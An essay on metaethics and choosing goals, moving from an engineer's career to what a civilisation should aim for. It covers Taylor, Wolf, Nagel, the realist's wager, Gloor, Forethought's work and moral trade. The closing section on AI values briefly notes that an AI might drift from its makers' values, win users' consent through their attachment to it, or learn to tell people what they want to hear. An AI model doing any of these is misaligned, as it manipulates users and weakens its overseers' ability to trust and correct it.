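Small experiments on brief prompts need independent replication before anyone relies on them. The groups in Boston had fewer than 50 people each. In groups that small, chance alone can produce large differences, and a modest real effect will usually go undetected unless chance exaggerates it. The single question that appeared to double donations therefore probably has a smaller effect than that. Durwin also did the canvassing himself and knew which question he had asked, so he may have unintentionally been more persuasive with some people. Young and Durwin report that canvassers who didn't know the hypothesis found the same basic pattern, which helps, but those canvassers were part of the same research project.

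Young and Durwin cite a better-known experiment as evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating. In it, people who had a chance to cheat claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles if they had first received a moral reminder. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories and found no such reduction in their main analysis, which covered 4,674 participants in 19 of the laboratories. This is a reason to expect the effects in the studies of realism and relativism to shrink or disappear in larger trials, though it doesn't refute those studies, which used different prompts.

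Even a reliable effect of this kind wouldn't show how people behave after holding a metaethical view for years. Young and Durwin mention a suggestion that such views may make no difference, because ethicists who disagree about metaethics don't seem to behave differently. They also expected realism to improve behaviour only where people already agree about what is right, as most do about helping poor children. Other researchers have linked belief in objective moral truths to suicide bombing. If realism makes people act more firmly on the values they already have, it could increase the nationalist's giving to the monument as well as the engineer's giving to the pipes.

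## How a person can choose a goal when the question is open

The engineer has to choose a career before anyone settles whether realism is true, and she may give each answer some chance of being right. She also wants her work to be meaningful, but philosophers disagree about what makes work meaningful.

### Sisyphus and his stone

In Greek myth, the gods condemned Sisyphus to push a stone up a hill forever and see it roll back down each time. Taylor (1967), in *The Meaning of Life*, treats this as a perfect picture of a meaningless existence because nothing comes of the work. Pushing a pebble would be just as pointless, even without the pain and effort.

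Taylor considers two ways of giving Sisyphus's life a meaning. In one, the stones stay at the top and he builds a beautiful temple from them. In the other, the stones still roll back, but the gods put a substance in his veins that makes him want only to roll stones. Taylor decides that the desire gives him the better kind of meaning, although the temple seems better at first. Real temples crumble, and if this one lasted, Sisyphus would eventually finish it and have nothing to do for eternity except look at it. Taylor concludes that meaning comes from within. A migrating bird would gain nothing from a comfortable cage, because it is driven to fly.

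On this view the engineer should choose whichever project she has the will to pursue. She needn't worry that her pipes will rust, or that the monument will become a curiosity like the pyramids. But the argument from boredom supports only part of Taylor's conclusion. Sisyphus would want something to do after finishing the temple, but he could build another, and his boredom doesn't show that building temples is no better than rolling the same stone forever. A child who survives cholera has also gained something, even though she will die one day.

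Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, thinks a Sisyphus drugged into contentment still lacks something. She can imagine only two ways he could find stone-rolling fulfilling. The drug either makes him see something in it that isn't there or dulls his mind so that he doesn't notice how futile it is. In both cases, he is worse off in at least one respect than before.

On Wolf's view, a life is meaningful when a person loves things that are worthy of love and acts on that love. A woman who lives for her pet goldfish loves something, but the goldfish isn't worthy enough. If Sisyphus's stone scared away vultures that would otherwise spread disease in a nearby village, but he didn't care about the villagers, Wolf sees no reason to call his life more meaningful. An engineer who built pipes that brought strangers water, but did it out of duty and hated every day of it, would be in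 a similar position.

Wolf thinks a worthy project must have value for more than the person who pursues it. This is easy to understand, since a chocolate benefits only the person who eats it, while a well benefits a village. She also thinks people can be mistaken about whether their projects have such value, which is harder to explain. A community's approval can't settle whether a project has it, because a large group can be wrong just as one person can. Wolf also doesn't see why an imaginary ideal judge's approval would *make* something valuable. She calls the objectivity of value an unsolved problem.

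Her test is generous in practice, because she expects that almost anything many people have valued for a long time is valuable, and monuments pass easily. She also requires a project to be valuable enough to deserve the time a person spends on it, given what else that person could do, and this requirement helps the engineer more. A goldfish's comfort may have some value, but not enough to deserve a whole life. The engineer can ask whether the monument is worth her career when she could work on clean water instead.

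Wolf's view requires only that thinking a project worthwhile doesn't make it so, which many anti-realists accept. Evers (2017), in *Meaning in life and the metaphysics of value*, argues that counterexamples to subjectivism about meaning do not show that meaning requires objective value. Blackburn's treatment of cruelty suggests one way to see this, since an expressivist can judge by her own standards that Sisyphus is wasting his life, however much he enjoys it.

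### Larger purposes

Nagel (1971), in *The Absurd*, argues that people who look for a goal so large that nobody could doubt its importance won't find one. People take their lives seriously, but they can step back and see their concerns as arbitrary, as if watching an ant struggle up a heap of sand. Nagel calls life absurd because people can't escape either point of view. A person who serves science, a revolution or the glory of God can step back from that as well. If we learned that other creatures had bred us for food, we would have a part in a larger plan, but our lives would seem no more meaningful to us.

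Nagel also rejects some popular reasons for despair. One is that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. He replies that, by the same reasoning, nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then. Not every action needs a further purpose either. A person can reasonably take an aspirin for a headache, or pull a child's hand away from a hot stove, without a theory of what life is for. The engineer could think of preventing cholera in the same way.

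Albert Camus wanted people to defy the absurd. Nagel finds this "romantic and slightly self-pitying" and recommends irony instead. One objection, from the blog Underground Thomist, is that if it makes a difference whether we live ironically or in despair, then something does matter. Nagel can answer that he is recommending irony by ordinary human standards, which he says we keep even when we step back.

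A more serious objection is that being able to doubt a belief is not a reason to think it false. A realist might step back from her belief that pain is bad, find that she can't defend it without circular reasoning, and still be right. Nagel compares the absurd to scepticism about the senses, which doesn't stop people from trusting what they see and touch. So his argument doesn't favour anti-realism, but it does suggest that the engineer wouldn't make her goal any safer from doubt by choosing her nation's glory over one village's wells on the grounds that the nation is bigger.

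### Helping the poor or doing whatever is best

Suppose the engineer has two colleagues, Nora and Ruth, who lay pipes in poor villages. Nora wants poor families to be healthy. Ruth wants to do whatever is best, and lays pipes because she believes that is best. Philosophers call Nora's motive *de re*, meaning that she cares about what makes the work good, in this case the families' health. They call Ruth's motive *de dicto*, meaning that she cares about the work because it fits the description "best".

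If they learned that their pipes leak lead into the water, both would stop, because the pipes were only a means. Their reactions would differ if someone persuaded them that the pipes work perfectly but the monument is the better final goal. Ruth could move to the monument without giving up anything she ultimately wanted. Nora might accept the argument and still want the families to be healthy, and she would feel she was abandoning them if she left. If both became convinced that there is no fact about what is best, Nora could go on as before, but Ruth would have lost her goal.

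This difference matters in a dispute about moral motivation. Internalists think that anyone who judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it, at least if she is rational. Externalists think the judgement motivates her only if she also has some separate desire. Michael Smith, an internalist, argues against externalism roughly as follows:

1. When a good person changes her mind about what is right, her motivation reliably changes too.
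2. Externalists can explain this only by saying that she has a standing desire to do whatever is right.
3. But good people care directly about things like kindness, fairness and other people's welfare. Making rightness itself one's basic concern is a fetish.
4. So externalists misdescribe good people.

An internalist can say instead that when a good person comes to believe she ought to help someone, she gains a new, direct concern for them.

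Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, challenges Smith's charge. Premise 3 is plausible for someone whose only moral motive is to do right. If Ruth visited a friend in hospital only because it was right, the friend might prefer that she stayed at home. But a person can care about her friends and also about doing right. Someone raised to despise slaves might feel no sympathy for them and begin to question slavery only because she wants to act rightly. Nora might be so fond of one village that she neglects another in greater need, and wanting to do what is best would give her a reason to check. The engineer would do well to have both motives, since each can correct the other.

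### Betting on realism

Ruth is more likely than her colleague to be attracted by the *realist's wager*. Parfit claimed that nothing would matter without irreducible truths about reasons. If he was right, nothing is at stake if such truths don't exist. A person who thinks them unlikely therefore has nothing to lose by acting as if they exist, and only the possibility that they do should influence her choice.

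The wager makes a difference only when the best choice under realism differs from the one a person would otherwise make. Suppose the engineer gives realism a 10% chance. If realism is true, she thinks the monument is better by 10 units of value, perhaps because national glory has irreducible worth. If realism is false, she has only her own concerns to go by, and they favour the pipes. The wagerer says those concerns would then count for nothing, but the engineer thinks they would still count for 5 units. The numbers are only illustrative.

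| What her concerns count for if realism is false | Expected advantage of the monument | Expected advantage of the pipes | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% × 10 = 1 | 90% × 0 = 0 | Monument |
| 5 | 10% × 10 = 1 | 90% × 5 = 4.5 | Pipes |

With these probabilities, the wager fails if her concerns count for more than about 1.1 units, a ninth of what is at stake under realism.

The calculation assumes that one scale can measure both what is objectively valuable and what she merely cares about. A wagerer could say that objective value is much weightier and change the 10 to 1,000, and the monument would win by 100 to 4.5. There is no neutral scale for deciding which number is right. The philosopher William MacAskill has pointed out that even the zero is questionable. If there are no facts about value, the pipes have no value to put into the calculation, not even zero.

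Carlsmith suggests that when two theories both value something, such as saving a life, it is natural to give it equal weight under each. He also warns against giving realism extra weight because objective value sounds grander. God's commands might sound grander still, and so might those of a monster who claims that his commands matter unimaginably more than God's.

Carlsmith's main argument against the wager involves an angel called Martha, who knows whether non-naturalist realism is true. She will give you a hundred dollars if it is, and burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive if it isn't. Someone who accepts the wager and gives realism a 1% chance should take the deal, because it is worth a dollar on average and the burning happens only if nothing matters. Carlsmith would refuse, as presumably almost everyone would.

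One problem with the deal is that nobody should be certain that nothing matters in a purely natural world. But the wager can give terrible advice even to people who aren't certain of this. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to non-naturalist realism, 1% to the view that things matter in a purely natural world, and 89% to nihilism, the view that there are no evaluative facts. Martha offers him a choice between a red button that saves one life if non-naturalist realism is true and a blue button that saves nine lives if it is false. He counts the red button as saving 0.1 lives that matter (10% × 1) and the blue as saving 0.09 (1% × 9). So he presses the red button, giving up a 90% chance of saving nine people for a 10% chance of saving one.

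Carlsmith's other objection is that people would still care about the children even if nihilism were true. He imagines three tribes who guard the same kind of temple. One tribe thinks an undetectable god floats above its temples, another thinks the god *is* the temples, and the third no longer believes in the god but loves its temples anyway. A sorcerer offers to add a few bricks to a temple in each of the first two tribes' lands and burn all thousand of the third tribe's temples. If the tribes consider only what protects the god, they will accept, but the third tribe can fairly ask why nothing else should count.

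A wagerer who says that the third tribe's love gives nobody a *reason* to refuse is assuming that only the reasons realists believe in count, which is what the two sides dispute. Whether someone should accept the wager therefore depends largely on what motivates her. Nora cares about the families whether or not realism is true, so the zero doesn't apply to her. It might apply to Ruth if she wants only what is best in the realist's sense, but if she would turn down Martha's deal for the children's sake, she wants something else as well. Carlsmith concedes that accepting the wager is better for a person who would otherwise become completely indifferent.

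### Gloor's life goals

Lukas Gloor, an anti-realist, has developed a way of thinking about what to live for that doesn't rely on stance-independent values. He defines a *life goal* as something a person wants for its own sake and has organised her life around achieving. She tries not to lose sight of it, pursues it outside working hours too, and looks for better ways to reach it. Many people have only what he calls life plans. For example, a doctor may care a great deal about saving lives at her hospital but never ask whether she could save more by giving to charity. Gloor doesn't think everyone needs a life goal. It can give a person a sense of purpose but can also exhaust her or make her a fanatic.

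He thinks people choose life goals much as they choose between skiing and staying at home, by imagining each future and seeing which one they are satisfied to choose. The engineer could start by listing the goals open to her, including some that nobody around her has suggested. She could then imagine living for each one. If she helped the villagers, she would have broken pumps and fundraising to deal with as well as their gratitude. She could also imagine building the monument instead, and thinking of those villagers on the day it opens.

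A person choosing a goal should also correct factual mistakes and ask whether the goal is really their own or only a way of coping. Gloor imagines a woman with agoraphobia whose life goal is to have happy moments near her house. He suspects she doesn't want this for its own sake, though he admits it is hard to say exactly what makes a goal unhealthy.

Finally, the engineer has to decide how much to settle now. She could commit to clean water. Or she could aim to do whatever she would endorse after long reflection. Gloor regards this as a placeholder, a strategy for working out her idealised values. She could also aim to be a certain kind of person instead of producing the greatest possible result. Gloor's example is Achilles, who wanted to be the bravest warrior and so never calculated whether a battle was worth the risk.

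Carlsmith describes how examining one's reactions can change a goal. A person eating pork chops hears about a man who plans to eat his dog and keeps it in a crate too small for it to roll over. She is horrified, and then remembers that farms treat pigs in much the same way. If this horrifies her equally, she has learned something about what she cares about. But she may feel nothing for the pigs. If she finds that she cares about dogs only because they have soft fur, she has to decide whether to let that guide her.

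A realist will object that Gloor's method finds only the goal a person is comfortable with. Gloor admits that people redescribe their options until they are comfortable, for example by treating a cold day's skiing as a chance to build resilience, and that this makes it easy to rationalise. A nationalist could follow every step and devote himself to the monument. Gloor answers that what is good for a person has to appeal to her by her own standards, and that she can weigh any consideration the realist thinks important. But a realist thinks some considerations are decisive even for people who give them no weight. Gloor's answer works only if realism is false, which he argues separately. Carlsmith, who doubts realism, concedes that talk of what one "cares about" is not enough in the face of a concentration camp, but he also wonders whether an extra realm of objective facts would be enough.

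The essay *Realism and Rationality* suggests that a committed anti-realist seems unable to be uncertain about what she ought to do, because she thinks there are no facts to be uncertain about. Gloor replies that she can be uncertain about what she would endorse after reflection, and about whether anti-realism is true. He also thinks reflection may leave several goals equally defensible. If it does, an anti-realist has nothing left to discover and has to choose one, while a realist may think she should keep looking.

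### What the engineer can settle now

The engineer can be fairly confident that preventing cholera deaths is worthwhile. Naturalists and most non-naturalists count the strangers' health as valuable, Scanlon thinks the strangers could object to a principle that neglects them, and she cares about them herself. An error theorist can want them to live without calling it good. Carlsmith also treats the badness of suffering as one of the basics that hold up whichever metaethical view is true. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since philosophers tend to reject any theory that implies that suffering doesn't matter. But it means she doesn't have to settle the metaethics before she starts.

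On nearly every view, she also has good reason to find out whether the wells are contaminated, whether the villagers want pipes and who will repair them. She should choose work she can care about, if only because people who hate their jobs tend to leave them. She shouldn't deceive or coerce people to get the pipes built. Kantians object to treating anyone that way, and Gloor thinks respect for other people's goals is especially important if no goal is objectively correct. She should also leave herself room to change course, because she might be wrong about what is valuable, if realism is true, or about what she would value on reflection, if subjectivism is true.

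Other choices depend much more on which position is true. If a stranger's good counts as much as her own, a person may have to give up nearly everything she has. Scanlon would probably ask less of her, and Harman even less. A hedonist might disagree with Scanlon about whether a monument that delights millions matters more than water for one hamlet, and with Moore about whether to save a wilderness that nobody will ever visit.

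The positions also conflict if she finds, after ten years of careful and well-informed thought, that she cares more about the monument. Street would tell her to build it, but a realist could tell her that she has reached the wrong conclusion.

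## What a civilisation should aim at when the question is open

The engineer can change careers if she decides she has misjudged what matters, but a civilisation can't reverse some of its choices. Extinction is the clearest example, and Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* gives another. The first people to settle other star systems may take control of nearly all the resources anyone will ever have, so a bad rule for dividing those resources could do damage for as long as civilisation lasts.

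A civilisation also has to act on behalf of people who disagree. If subjectivism is true, the engineer needs to work out only what she would value on reflection. But when a rich society chooses between pipes and a monument, its members may value different things even on reflection, and then no single set of values settles what the society should do.

### Whether people would come to agree

One hope is that people will eventually work out what is best and then do it. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill examine this hope in *Convergence and Compromise*, their August 2025 essay for Forethought. A surprising number of their early readers thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a very good future, because he would discover what was valuable and come to want it. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more pessimistic. Their argument is roughly this:

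1. Only a narrow range of possible futures are very good.
2. If realism is true, people may come to agree about what is best, but many of them won't care enough to pursue it.
3. If subjectivism is true, people will care about their own considered values, but those values will differ.
4. So in either case, most people probably won't unite in pursuing a very good future.

In support of premise 2, they suggest that the true morality would probably strike most people as weird, or even alien. If internalists are right that moral beliefs motivate by their nature, people may avoid learning the truth, much as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. If externalists are right, people may accept the truth and do nothing, like those who believe they should give more but don't.

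This premise is less convincing for some kinds of realism than for others. Boyd thinks goodness consists largely in meeting human needs, which most people already care about. Rawlette believes the value of an experience is part of how it feels. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that people might converge if this is true, since anyone who had the experience would be inclined to think it good. But a person could still prefer to have such experiences herself rather than provide them for strangers.

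Premise 3 depends on how many details a moral view has to settle. Suppose two people reflect for years and both become classical utilitarians. They still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If no stance-independent fact settles this, their shared human nature is unlikely to lead them to the same answer out of such a vast range. They may also reflect differently, one relying on simple principles and the other on her intuitions about cases. The agreement we see today is weak evidence that they would converge, because views that are developing in different directions can be close together at first and still end up far apart.

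Better advice might not bring them together either. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad logic, but people might choose ones that share their outlook, as politicians usually do with their advisers. Wealth could make people more generous, since someone who has everything she wants for herself may spend the rest on others, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

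A civilisation may fall short of what is best if nobody aims at it. Adam Smith observed that we owe our dinner to the butcher's and the baker's regard for their own interest, not to their benevolence. Markets made people richer this way because both sides of a trade usually gain. But people who pursue only their own good have no such reason to create happy lives that do nothing for them, or to treat well those who can't offer anything in return.

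### How narrow the target is

Disagreement would matter much less if many different futures were nearly as good as the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. On their measure, a future has half that value if getting it for certain is as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction.

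By this measure, a mostly great future looks easy to reach. One candidate is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are free and wonderfully happy, wars have ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and finm (2025; "finm" is Moorhouse's username) admit that intuition strongly favours having this for certain over a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. But they think the intuition is mistaken, for two reasons.

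A single flaw could ruin an otherwise wonderful future. For example, its citizens might own vast numbers of conscious digital minds and treat them as software, without anyone noticing that this was wrong. Forethought illustrates this with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1. With five factors, the average factor scores 0.5, but the average future scores only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The best future in a thousand scores about 0.48. A future with six factors that score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average factor of 0.78 but a value of only 0.02.

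The result depends on multiplying the factors. If value were their average, one low score would reduce it only a little. Multiplying makes sense for some pairs of factors. For example, a larger population adds nothing if its members' lives are worthless. Multiplying makes less sense for other pairs. A world of happy, free people who are all much alike may be missing something, but it is hard to believe it is nearly worthless.

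In the discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, Carl Shulman objected that extreme fragility also weakens the case for trying to help. If a hundred things must go right, a civilisation that fixes one will still fail at many others, so more is at stake in worlds where things tend to go right together. MacAskill replied that this is a serious problem with a hundred factors but perhaps not with five, and Moorhouse added that making the factors more correlated would itself help. If all five factors in the model always had the same score, the average future would score 1/6, about five times as much as before, even though no factor had improved on average.

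Their other reason concerns scale. Total utilitarians think that twice as many equally happy people are twice as good. Humanity could potentially reach about 20 billion galaxies, so on this view a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Total utilitarians would also have to prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to our solar system. Many people will take this as a reason to reject total utilitarianism.

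They could instead say that there is a limit to how good a future can be. Forethought argues that most such views are demanding too. Suppose that one star system full of good lives gets halfway to the upper limit, and that bad lives count in the same way towards a lower limit. If a single star system contained terrible lives, their badness would cancel half of the maximum, and even an otherwise almost perfect civilisation across 10²² stars would no longer be mostly great. A less demanding view subtracts the bad from the good *before* applying the limit. Forethought finds this implausible, partly because a tiny shift in the balance could then turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one. A critic may find that implication easier to accept than a gamble on extinction.

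Whether realism is true also makes a difference here. A realist can say that our intuitions, which come from life on one planet, are wrong about the value of galaxies. But suppose a subjectivist finds on reflection that she wants people to be happy and free and doesn't mind how many galaxies they fill. On her own view she has made no mistake, and a wide range of futures would satisfy her. *Viatopia and Buy-In* suggests that most people are "satisficers" of roughly this kind, who are content once their main needs and desires are met. So premise 1 is weakest if subjectivism is true, which is the case premise 3 is about.

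In *The Saturation View*, MacAskill has since defended a view that would make the target narrow for another reason. On this view, a new life adds less value if many similar lives already exist. A future full of joyful and varied human lives might then achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, because it would leave out the valuable lives very different minds could have. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that he still assumes a theorist can derive the best future. It treats variety as the condition under which value arises, which is a reason to let people experiment rather than steer them towards a target.

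### Why not seek power?

If very good futures are rare and other people won't come to share your values, you may seem to have a reason to seize as much power as you can. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three scenarios. In the first, hardly anyone who starts with different values would converge, even under good conditions. In the second, humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. In the third, a fairly large share of humans, aliens and AI systems would converge.

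They think the second scenario is less likely than people suppose. If very good futures are rare, shared human preferences aren't specific enough to pick one out. Something about the world itself, such as the strength of the arguments for one view, would have to lead people to the same view, and it would presumably lead aliens there too.

If the first scenario is real, suppose a woman holds a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on track to have a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she held all the power. She might multiply her power by a hundred through a lifetime of effort. If broad convergence is real, suppose civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, will achieve on average 10% of the value of the best future. The table compares what she could achieve in each case.

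| Scenario | What she does | Expected value before | Expected value after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no convergence | Makes herself 100 times as powerful | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 1 million |
| Broad convergence | Raises the chance of survival from 80% to 80.001% | 8% | 8.0001% | 1 in 1 million |

She does better by helping everyone if a life's work can raise the chance of survival by more than one part in 100,000. Moorhouse and MacAskill judge that it can, but they don't derive this from evidence.

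The comparison also leaves out how likely each scenario is. If she thinks the first is nine times as likely as broad convergence, helping is the better choice only if she can raise the chance of survival by more than 0.009 percentage points. The comparison also measures the best future by her own values on the same scale as the best future by values nearly everyone would share, and the realist's wager had the same difficulty. MacAskill says he would probably care more about the cosmic future if there were broad convergence, but he calls this a much more debatable reason.

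The calculation is least reassuring about people who are already powerful, because Moorhouse and MacAskill make an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously, as a head of state might. They note that there may be other arguments against seeking power. One is that most people's values, objective or not, include not wanting to dominate others.

### Reflecting before acting

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection". As Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes it, humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what the most flourishing society would be. The point of waiting is to have this debate before making irreversible choices.

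This proposal doesn't require realism. Realists should expect an inquiry that could end in a discovery, while subjectivists should expect it to help people find out what they themselves would value, though those people may end up disagreeing more than when they began.

A serious objection is that somebody would have to stop impatient groups from claiming the galaxies in the meantime, and an authority strong enough to do that could also impose its own values. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists "explicitly temporary commitments" as one way to keep options open, but a temporary authority may refuse to step down.

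### Extrapolating what humanity would want

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and should act where those wishes agree. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* defends indirect plans of this kind. It argues that a small group that gained the power to steer the future shouldn't impose its personal vision, but also couldn't sensibly settle every detail at once by a worldwide vote. The post predicts that anyone who thinks hard about how such a group could avoid a tragedy will reinvent some of Yudkowsky's ideas.

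The plan starts from what people value, so it doesn't require realism. But it works only if people's extrapolated wishes agree on enough to act on. That is the second of Moorhouse and MacAskill's scenarios, and they doubt it. If they are right, the AI would find agreement on little beyond basics such as preventing disease, and would have no instructions for the rest.

The AI's designers would also have to choose how to extrapolate people's wishes, and Carlsmith's galaxy-brained self shows how much the result depends on the method. They would then have to decide whose wishes to include. Rawls's veil of ignorance gave different results depending on whether the strangers were behind it. Similarly, the AI might fund a monument if it consulted only the citizens of one proud country.

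### Trading between moral views

People who will never agree can still make deals. In a 2015 paper, Ord called an exchange "moral trade" when each side thinks it leaves the world better. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. If Bob starts recycling in return for Annie not littering, both think the world has improved.

Future deals could be much larger. Most people might want a common-sense utopia nearby, while a small group of utilitarians might want to fill the universe with happiness. If the majority took the Milky Way and the utilitarians took every other galaxy, both would get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought has suggested a similar deal, in which humanity would use nearby space according to present human values and distant regions to produce as much value as possible.

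Trade works best when people want different things. Two groups who want to fill the same galaxies with worship of rival gods have little to offer each other, even though their values might look almost identical to an outsider. But one project can sometimes serve two different values. An engineer and a nationalist could agree to build a magnificent aqueduct, which would carry clean water and give the nation something to boast about.

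Moral trade doesn't depend on realism, because people can bargain over any values they have. Realists have an extra reason to like it, because if only a small minority ever discovers the moral truth and cares about it, trade might let that minority achieve much of what matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is the most likely route to a mostly great future if such futures are rare. It works only if power is spread widely enough for the minority to have some and majorities don't ban what the minority values.

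Threats are the most serious danger. The nationalist could threaten to foul the strangers' wells unless the engineer helped to pay for his monument. If she paid, she would lose money she could have spent on pipes, and if she refused, he might carry out the threat. Either way, the world would be worse by her standards than if he had never been there. People who care about others are especially easy to threaten, and they may be less willing to make threats themselves. If bad things outweigh good ones, or take fewer resources to produce, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value that trade had created. Forethought doubts that all the parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

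### Keeping good options open

MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one form it could take. He compares viatopia to a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but knows that an education will keep her options open. A viatopian society would have wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and ways of settling conflicts without war. It would also encourage people to reflect on their values and would try to let better arguments win.

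MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which aims directly for an ideal society. Past utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, now look alarming, and he expects ours would look no better to our descendants. He also contrasts it with Karl Popper's piecemeal engineering, in which a society solves its most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this is not enough when many huge problems arise at once and someone has to decide which to tackle first.

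Viatopia doesn't depend on realism either. A realist can see it as a good position from which to find the truth, and a subjectivist can see it as a good position from which people can work out what they want and bargain for it. But it isn't neutral between values. People in some religious and conservative traditions think that wealth and new technology erode the ways of life that matter most, and they would see getting there as a loss.

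In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader raised a more practical objection. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think humanity will probably miss the best futures whatever it does, so the reader asked why we shouldn't just make society reliably better from where it is now. The reader cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal. Moorhouse replied that aiming for great futures is only a rule of thumb, and that he hopes the two approaches will recommend similar policies. Both, for instance, count against concentrating power. The objection still matters where the approaches conflict. A society that let the strangers die of cholera so that it could invest in its own wisdom would be accepting certain deaths for a doubtful gain.

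### Choosing values for AI systems

Companies that train AI systems already face a version of this choice. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its general-purpose Claude models, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from them. *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'* (Sibarium, 2026) takes its title from a remark by one of the ethicists who work on Claude's values. An anti-realist can want an AI to be honest and kind as firmly as a realist can. Metaethics matters more when an AI's reasoning leads it away from its makers' values. The AI may have discovered a moral truth if realism is true, but under subjectivism its conclusion has authority only for people who would accept it on reflection. A developer who is unsure could tell the system to follow a universal ethics if there is one and humanity's considered values if there isn't, but the system would then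 have to work out which case it was in. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that no fixed statement of values will be enough for very capable systems. Data about what people choose doesn't determine what they ought to choose, values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, and the meaning of the words can shift. For example, an assistant told to get users' consent might obtain it from people who agree only because they have grown attached to the assistant. Realists and anti-realists can both accept this as a reason to keep an AI's values open to revision, but revision can also make them worse. Moorhouse points out that people don't agree on what good moral reasoning looks like, which makes it hard to train, so an AI might learn to tell people what they want to hear.
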